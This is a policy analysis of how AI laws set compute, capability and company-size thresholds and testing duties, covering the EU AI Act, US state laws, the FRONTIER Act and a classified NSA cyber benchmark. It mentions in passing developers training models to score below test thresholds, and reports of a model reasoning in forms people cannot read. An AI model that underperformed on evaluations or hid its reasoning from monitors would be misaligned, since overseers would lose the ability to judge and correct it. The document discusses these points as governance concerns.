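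In response to the first half of this argument, the Transformer essay says that without a threshold, every new model would need costly tests for dangerous abilities, and start-ups would suffer most. The essay leaves the second half open. It defends thresholds as a way to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, and sets aside how to deal with its later spread. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests, as a partial answer, that if the largest developers find a dangerous ability first, others may have time to prepare defences before cheaper models acquire it. Whether they would have enough time is an empirical question, and at threefold yearly gains the time could be short.

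Ball also argued that SB 1047 would probably not have covered OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering. Transformer suggested that thresholds count the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and perhaps also the computing power used to run the model. California's SB 53 has since included reinforcement learning in its threshold, but not the running of the model.

He also worried that a developer might split a training run among several data centres to avoid identity checks on large customers. The law would still apply, because splitting the run does not change the total compute used to train the model, but the regulator might never find out. Transformer considers this unlikely, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

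Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn raise a different concern about incentives, that a developer might stop training just below the threshold and release a model with more errors than it would otherwise have had. They still accept the need for a clear rule, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them.

### Ways to adjust a threshold

The simplest way to keep a threshold up to date is to schedule regular reviews. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US federal agencies in which every agency said periodic reviews had led to substantive improvements at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to conduct reviews when a rule set a clear interval. But a review does not itself change the threshold, and a legislature may take years to act on one.

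Delegating the decision to a regulator is faster. In the United States, Congress could let an agency issue a new threshold at once and take public comments afterwards. Developers would get less warning, so this procedure is better suited to a sudden discovery that smaller models are dangerous than to routine changes.

A relative threshold moves without anyone choosing a new number. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which the regulator identifies the largest model trained so far every three months. Any model trained in the next three months would be covered if it was at least a tenth of that size. The appeal is that the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, as the last row of the table above shows. Epoch AI's database defines a frontier model even more simply, as one that ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released.

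This rule keeps the workload stable, but it can exempt new models that are just as capable as those it used to cover. Suppose the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. Another company can now train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and owe no duties, although the same model would have been covered three months earlier. The rule also depends on the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish only the resulting threshold. Models already covered should stay covered, or one company's training run could release its competitors from their duties.

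A cost condition also raises a threshold automatically. Ball observed that as prices fell, it would have taken more compute to meet the $100 million condition in SB 1047. None of the three state laws now has such a condition.

Some researchers would account for better training methods by measuring "effective compute", much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years' time would count as using about 10^26 of today's FLOP. This adjustment would keep the threshold tied to capability, but researchers have no agreed way to calculate it. The choice of performance test could decide whether a model was covered, so developers would lose the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive.

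Counting the computing power used to run a model is harder still, because total use mainly reflects the model's popularity. A dense model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. If it gives 100 million answers a day of 10,000 tokens each, it passes 10^26 FLOP in about four months without becoming any more capable. A single user who runs it 1,000 times on one hard problem, with answers of the same length, may get a much better result while using only 8 × 10^18 FLOP.

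The computing power used on each task is therefore more informative than the total, but the user or the company running the model often controls it, and the developer may not. Ansari proposes regulating use directly and keeping training thresholds as a first screen. He rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and finds that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial production. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and monitoring individual queries raises privacy problems that counting training compute does not. The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed on five. For now, it seems more practical to make developers test a covered model with as much computing power per task as its users will have.

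### Who may change each threshold

| Instrument | Who can act | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | When necessary |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides | Up or down | Review by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services reviews definitions | No limit reported | No interval reported |
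| Illinois SB 315 | No reviewing body reported | Legislature can amend | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years |

California's review must consider technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The law's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes New York's office as responsible for "updating definitions", but it uses the same words for California's department, which can only make recommendations. The description therefore does not settle whether New York's office can itself change the threshold.

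The European Commission has the widest power to update a threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, directs it to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, but the article contains no rule for which should prevail.

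Governments have pressed the Commission to use this power since at least mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption of risk. An internal Commission note listed reviewing the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission had still not committed to a change.

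The EU amended the AI Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes its main effects as later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement. The rules for general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore appears to still be in place in December 2026.

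The FRONTIER Act would let a US regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to choose the level that best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms made models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous, following that direction would require a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary could not set. The bill as introduced would also preempt similar state rules, so only Congress could extend coverage to those models.

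Its timing rules are better suited to a power to both raise and lower the threshold. A new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication. That delay gives developers useful notice when a lower threshold is about to cover them, but when the threshold rises, it only prolongs duties that the regulator has already judged unnecessary. Replacing "increase" with "increase or decrease" would let the regulator lower the threshold too, and keeping the delay only for decreases would end unnecessary duties sooner.

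## Thresholds based on capability and on company size

Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do and whether its developer has the means to control the risks. Both matter more to legislators than compute does, and they can base a threshold on either one directly. A capability threshold covers any model that can perform a stated dangerous task, however little compute was used to train it. This targets the danger more closely, but capability is hard to establish. A company-size threshold is based on the developer's revenue or spending. Regulators can establish revenue easily but learn little about the model from it.

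### Writing a capability threshold

Whoever writes a capability threshold must name the dangerous ability, choose a test for it, set the score that brings a model under the law and appoint someone to decide whether a model has reached that score. Developers therefore have a reason to want their models to score lower.

Suppose a legal threshold is based on a model's hacking ability. "Hacking" is too vague to enforce, so the law might specify finding unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploiting them without human help. The test could use 50 current programs, which the regulator keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them. A model might count as having this ability if it produced a working attack on at least 10. A government laboratory could run the test, and the regulator could rule on the result.

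The score means little unless the law also fixes how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into any given program in a single attempt. With one attempt at each, it will probably succeed against two or three of the 50 and fail the test. With 20 independent attempts at each program, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The model would then break into about 32 programs and pass easily. A developer hoping to stay outside the law would prefer a test that allows only one attempt, but a determined attacker can make 20.

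A capability threshold does not go out of date when training methods improve. If developers can produce the same hacking ability with a ninth of the compute in two years' time, the smaller model will still meet the threshold. The threshold also exempts large models that lack the ability. However, it covers only the abilities that someone thought to name, and developers get little warning that a model will be covered, since they can't test it before it exists. They can also train a model to do badly on a test they know about.

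### Testing before the duty to test applies

The main difficulty with requiring safety tests only for models with a dangerous ability is that someone must test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A developer that never looks for the ability can honestly say that it doesn't know of any duty to test. A compute threshold avoids this problem because developers can calculate the amount of compute from their own records.

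Legislators can avoid this circularity by using two stages. An easily measured fact, such as the model's training compute or the company's size, triggers a short initial test, and the result determines whether the remaining duties apply. Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a filter has this structure.

An initial test can save a lot of money by limiting full assessments to the models that need them. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 32 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Suppose an initial test costs $200,000, a full assessment costs $5 million (both prices are invented), and a quarter of the models need the full assessment. Fully assessing all 32 would cost $160 million, while testing all 32 and fully assessing eight would cost $46.4 million. The initial test would add about 3% to the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the computing in a 10^25 FLOP training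 run. As long as the initial test is cheap, a law can set its compute trigger low enough to catch efficient models without burdening harmless ones much.

The initial test should use a lower capability threshold than the full assessment, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary assessment, whereas a miss ends the scrutiny of a dangerous model. Some duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, have to begin when the model meets the compute trigger, before the test result is known. A single test is also not enough, because users may later give the model better tools.

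To catch dangerous models that fall below the initial trigger, a regulator needs the power to act on other evidence, such as a surprising benchmark result or an incident.

### Designation by the European Commission

The EU's AI Act contains a power of this kind. Under Article 52, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the act lists what the Commission must consider:

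- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it
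- the number of registered end users

Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations measures capability directly. The annex does not weight the criteria or set a passing score, so the Commission could designate a small model that is unusually good at designing viruses, or a less capable one that much of European business depends on. This flexibility suits a power meant for exceptions, but a developer whose model falls below 10^25 FLOP cannot calculate whether the Commission will designate it. Even the figure of 10,000 business users determines only whether a model has a large reach, not whether it poses systemic risk.

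The act reduces this uncertainty by requiring the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and by letting a developer with new reasons ask for a reassessment, at the earliest six months after designation. It also partly addresses the circularity, because the scientific panel can ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer that has no duty to run safety tests.

### The classified US benchmark

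The US government has adopted something closer to a pure capability threshold. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions neither training compute nor company revenue. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies.

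The developer of a designated model is invited to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose which partners get it early. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It also sets no trigger for starting the process. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but need not. The NSA therefore depends on developers to bring it the models it is supposed to identify.

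The government appears to have set the threshold but has not published it. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had met the deadline and that both the benchmarks and the thresholds were classified. The framework itself is not classified, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

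It is also unclear how regularly the process runs. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that talks with developers were under way but did not say whether the early-access arrangement was fully working, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later confirmed that the administration had reviewed his company's GPT-6 Astra model before release. In NDTV Profit's account, *OpenAI Astra*, he did not say whether the NSA had designated the model.

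The voluntary American testing scheme exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, however capable they are. Officials told developers about the exemption on 4 August, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. It applies to American models such as Meta's Llama as well as to Chinese models, which the scheme had little prospect of testing before release anyway. Developers cannot recall an open model once its dangerous abilities come to light.

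### Secrecy and predictability

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the scheme but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Keeping the test questions secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold.

Defenders of the wider secrecy make two further points. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that there is little to hide, because nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the scheme mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private in any case. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants a "flexible" framework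 and said a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" completing its own process. That is a fair objection to thresholds written into a statute, but it does not justify secrecy, since an agency can publish a threshold and revise it later.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a public threshold based on computing power or capability, with classified tests for models that meet it. Developers would then know whether to expect a review without seeing the tests. She offers US export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government has published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

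Unpredictable government intervention disrupted access to AI models in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both for all customers. By 1 July the department was preparing to lift the controls, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. In the meantime, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and did not get approval for a broad launch until July.

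*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The export controls rest on a separate legal power, so they do not prove the NSA's designation is binding, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate would reasonably consider them. The think tank also warns that secret rules would let an administration favour one company or political party over another without anyone finding out.

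Secrecy can also favour large companies if they see the rules early and can prepare while others have to guess. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the separate problem that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. The federation would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Their assessments would improve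 decisions without revealing the test, though a developer still could not predict the outcome. A workable compromise would be to publish the capability being tested, the initial trigger and the deadline for a decision, and keep only the test tasks and detailed results secret.

### Developers' own capability levels

The state laws already combine a compute trigger with capability thresholds that developers write themselves. California's SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The federal FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.

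OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models into levels by what they can do, and each level determines the safeguards OpenAI must have in place before it develops the model further or releases it. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company said that Astra, if given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

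Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) describes two of the tests. Astra achieved a perfect score on known vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, a public benchmark. It also found two previously unknown flaws during an internal evaluation, which OpenAI had designed so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. The perfect score shows that Astra's ability exceeded what the benchmark could measure, but not by how much. The two new flaws are more direct evidence of the ability OpenAI described, although two discoveries do not establish that Astra can attack "many" systems. A company can use its judgement to decide whether two are enough, but a law that imposed penalties would have to specify the number.

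Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks to strengthen its protections and initially limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users. A developer can also act faster than a regulator, since it can test a model throughout training. But the company that defines the level and interprets the results loses revenue when a model reaches that level. The NSA has a similar double role but no commercial interest. If the law attaches heavier duties to each company's own levels, it rewards companies that define those levels loosely. Common definitions would remove that reward and let a regulator compare developers' results.

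Capability levels also leave out features that affect risk. Several researchers worried less about Astra's hacking than about reports that it did some of its reasoning in internal calculations that people cannot read. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was working to preserve its ability to monitor the model's reasoning. A threshold based on cyber capability would treat two equally skilled models alike even if people could monitor the reasoning of only one.

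About a week after the Astra announcement, OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules based on capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists what it wanted:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity requirements
- clear rules for reporting incidents
- mandatory monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends
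- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- mandatory tests of alignment before deployment

The list contains duties but does not identify the capability that would trigger them, which is the harder part of a capability-based law. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Critics have accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of supporting rules that would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Large developers can afford these duties more easily, but that is a reason to adjust the duties to company size rather than to reject testing.

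### Company-size tests

All three state laws adjust their duties by company size. A developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Including affiliates prevents a rich company from avoiding the duties of a large developer by placing its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The FRONTIER Act would combine revenue with spending on AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

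| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Period | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, large | Above $500 million | No condition | Previous calendar year | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months | Safety framework, annual audit, registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months | Continuing review by an independent verification organisation |

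The federal bill's revenue condition is much easier to meet. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the state figure. Whether the bill covers a start-up would therefore usually depend on the spending condition. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion pays for the computing in about 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, though companies also spend much of their budgets on salaries and experiments. The bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the revenue and spending amounts but not lower them. Trahan's planned revision could change the amounts.

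Regulating companies makes sense partly because many precautions apply to the whole company rather than to one model. A developer uses the same security staff to protect all its model weights, and its rules for how employees use unreleased models apply across the company. Revenue is also hard to dispute because auditors already check it, and better training methods do not make a revenue figure obsolete. Larger companies can more easily afford testing. A $5 million assessment takes 1% of annual revenue for a company at the state threshold, but 12.5% for one with $40 million in revenue.

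The main objection to a threshold based on company size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Investors often pay for training, so a company can spend heavily before it sells anything. The Straits Times reports that open models from Chinese developers now rival the best American ones, and that the release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, in July 2026 shook investors' confidence in the US lead. This shows that a company need not be an established giant to compete near the frontier, though it does not show that Moonshot built its model cheaply.

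The FRONTIER Act's spending condition only partly addresses this objection, because a developer must also meet the revenue condition. A research company that spent $5 billion of its investors' money over three years and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Requiring either high revenue or high spending would cover such a company. Under the state test, a company whose revenue rises from $100 million one year to $2 billion the next does not count as large until the following January, even if it releases its most dangerous model in the meantime.

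### Three developers under each rule

Three invented companies, all selling in both the EU and the United States, show how much the choice of test matters.

Alder is a start-up that earned $40 million last year and $90 million over three years. It has spent $600 million on AI in that time and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a computing cost of about $140 million.

Birch earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI over three years. Its best model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own. Birch has never trained a larger model, and it keeps the weights private.

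Cedar earns $30 million a year and has spent far less than $1 billion on AI. It took an open model whose developer reported using 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, added 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and published the new weights. The total is 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Covered | Covered | Not covered; modification is under a third of the original compute |
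| EU designation under Annex XIII | Not needed | Not needed | Possible |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Covered, without the duties of a large developer | Not covered | Unclear; at most the duties of a small developer |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Lowest tier | Not covered | Unclear; lowest tier at most |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary, if the model passes the cyber benchmark | Voluntary, and a likely candidate | Exempt as an open-weight model |
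| Developer's own capability levels | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Two-stage law: initial test above 10^25 FLOP in total, or for companies spending $1 billion on AI | Tested | Tested, then probably full duties | Tested |

The American rules are easiest on Birch, although it is the richest of the three and has a demonstrably dangerous model. Its revenue does not matter under the state laws or the federal bill, because both consider company size only for developers that have already crossed 10^26 FLOP. Only the voluntary federal process might examine its model before release. Alder, which has a larger model and far less money, has to meet the states' basic duties. If Alder spent another $400 million within the 36-month period, the FRONTIER Act would move it into the large tier, but the state laws would still treat it as small until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

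The AI Act covers both Alder and Birch because its compute threshold is lower and does not depend on revenue. It does not cover Cedar unless the Commission learns of the modified model and designates it. Under the two-stage law in the last row, Birch's spending alone would trigger an initial test, even if it had trained its model with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Spending on AI is a better trigger than revenue, which would also bring in banks and retailers with only a minor interest in AI.

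Cedar is the hardest case for the two-stage law. Its reinforcement learning cost about $3.5 million, so a $200,000 initial test would add nearly 6% to that cost. The regulator could make testing cheaper by letting Cedar rely on the original developer's results and test only for abilities that its own training could plausibly have improved.

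## What a law can require developers to test

A law can impose testing duties of varying strictness on the developers it covers. The weakest duty is to publish the results of whatever tests the developer chose to run. A stricter law requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it, or lets a regulator set minimum requirements for that framework. An even stricter law can demand a stated level of safety, or forbid release until someone outside the company has cleared the model. The three state laws go no further than requiring developers to write and follow their own frameworks.

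### Disclosure, frameworks and minimum requirements

The transparency-report rules in California's SB 53 impose the weakest form of the duty. A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It does not have to run any particular test, and a bad result does not stop the release. A small developer does not have to report safety tests.

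The federal FRONTIER Act appears to extend the duty to report results to every frontier developer, but the duty covers only assessments conducted under the developer's framework. The bill requires only large developers to have a framework, so a small one would have nothing to report. Deleting the reference to the framework would close that gap.

Disclosure puts some pressure on developers even if the law requires no tests. A developer that reports a dangerous result and releases the model anyway risks criticism and lawsuits, and the bill prohibits knowingly inaccurate statements in the report. But this pressure also gives developers a reason not to test for dangers, since they don't have to report on tests they haven't run.

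The state laws reduce that problem by requiring large developers to plan their testing. Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them, applies safeguards and reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

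The words "comply with" turn the company's own promises into legal duties. They also give companies a reason to keep those promises vague, because a promise of "appropriate cyber evaluations" is much harder to break than a promise of 20 attempts at each of 50 programs. A company can also rewrite its framework to weaken its promises. The FRONTIER Act would let it make a material change and publish the justification up to 30 days later. By then, it might already have released the model under the weaker terms.

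Section 3 of the bill limits this freedom. It would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. This is firmer than the June 2026 draft, under which the Secretary of Commerce "would be authorized", but not required, to set minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

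The regulations must address every item on the bill's list for frameworks, including thresholds, assessments and the use of third parties. They could set the number of attempts in a hacking test or the score at which safeguards become compulsory. But because the bill only requires them to "address" each item, a regulator who disliked the law could restate the list in slightly different words. Developers must also publish their first frameworks a year after enactment, so if the regulator misses its deadline by six months, developers will write those frameworks without any minimum standards to meet.

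California may take the same step. In November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards. They would also require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### A required level of safety

A developer can follow a well-designed testing procedure and still release a dangerous model. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, dealt with this by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The FRONTIER Act defines a different standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if its precautions ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

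Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

If the developer expects $50 billion in benefits, the model passes. But the probability estimate is little better than a guess. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss is anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the assessor's choice of estimate decides whether the model passes.

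The standard also lets a developer leave out a worthwhile safeguard if the model's benefits already exceed its risk, and better estimates would not fix this. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. It would reduce the expected loss by $9 billion, but the developer could still leave it out. The standard also allows more risk for more useful models, so a model with $200 billion in benefits could pass with a chance of catastrophe just under 20%. British workplace safety law avoids this by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Congress could similarly require developers to add safeguards until no further one would reduce the expected loss by more than it costs.

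There is still a good case for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. A law that allowed no catastrophic risk might ban a model that could speed up the search for new medicines. Weighing them also requires the developer to state its assumptions. Drug regulators already accept serious side effects when a treatment is valuable enough. But patients usually receive both the benefits and the side effects of a drug, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used the model.

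The standard would be less strict in practice than its wording implies. It applies to very large developers, and an independent verification organisation would assess their precautions. If the organisation found a shortfall, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about it. The bill's penalties cover failures such as denying access or not filing a report, but the section on verification does not penalise falling short of the standard. The organisation would have to refer a shortfall to the Secretary of Commerce only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model.

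### Clearance before release

The best-known federal bill on clearance is S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. Under the bill, as summarised in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model, or publish its weights, without complying. The department's tests would include classified evaluations and attempts to get past the model's safeguards using methods at least as strong as those seen in real attacks.

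Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the bill as keeping a system off the market until it meets the required safety criteria. LegisLetter describes a weaker condition, under which a developer has to participate but could still sell a model that did badly in every test.

S. 2938 might lead to a pass mark later. The bill text on Congress.wiki requires the department to send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. Testing first makes sense if nobody yet knows where the pass mark should be, but creating one would take another act of Congress. The bill has not left committee and will lapse in January.

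A deadline can also weaken a mandatory evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it did not finish in time. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 23 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027. If CAISI could evaluate only 12 of them in time, the other 11 would be released without a finished evaluation. Removing the deadline would delay those 11 releases indefinitely. Allowing CAISI one extension, if it gives written reasons, would be a reasonable compromise, but an understaffed agency would soon use it up.

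Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now supports giving the government authority to block AI models it considers unsafe. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk. He went much further on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he proposed independent testing backed by that authority.

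His company's draft bill, shared with Congress by early November, is more cautious. It would require testing for serious risks, but the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). The draft therefore puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a clearance rule keeps a model off the market until the developer satisfies the examiner.

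Some bills that promise checks before release don't require developers to get approval first. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the forthcoming SAFE AI Act, said companies should show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes mandatory frameworks and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but no approval before release. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), model legislation from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would require independent testing before a system is used or deployed and would ban the most dangerous systems.

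### The European Union's duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm or ignore its safeguards. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. The article doesn't specify which protocols to use or what result counts as a pass.

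The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, and one that does not must show the Commission another adequate method. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a process that the developer must complete before release:

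1. Identify the risks. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and look for other systemic risks its model may pose.
2. Analyse each risk. The developer evaluates the model, gathers other evidence such as past incidents, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity.
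3. Decide whether each risk is acceptable. The developer compares its findings with risk tiers that it has defined in its framework, largely in terms of capability, and leaves a safety margin for error.
4. Act on the decision. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.

The developer then sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The developer can release the model without the office's approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order developers to restrict or withdraw them.

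The EU therefore forbids a signatory to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, but lets the signatory define "unacceptable". This is stronger than the state laws, which require a developer to review its results before release but do not specify when it must stop. A developer with lenient tiers could still pass its own test. The main check is the AI Office, which would need the staff and the will to challenge the tiers.

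CSIS notes that the AI Act itself does not require third-party evaluation. The Code does, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A signatory that finds nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it chooses how much to allow.

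### Choosing the risks and what to measure

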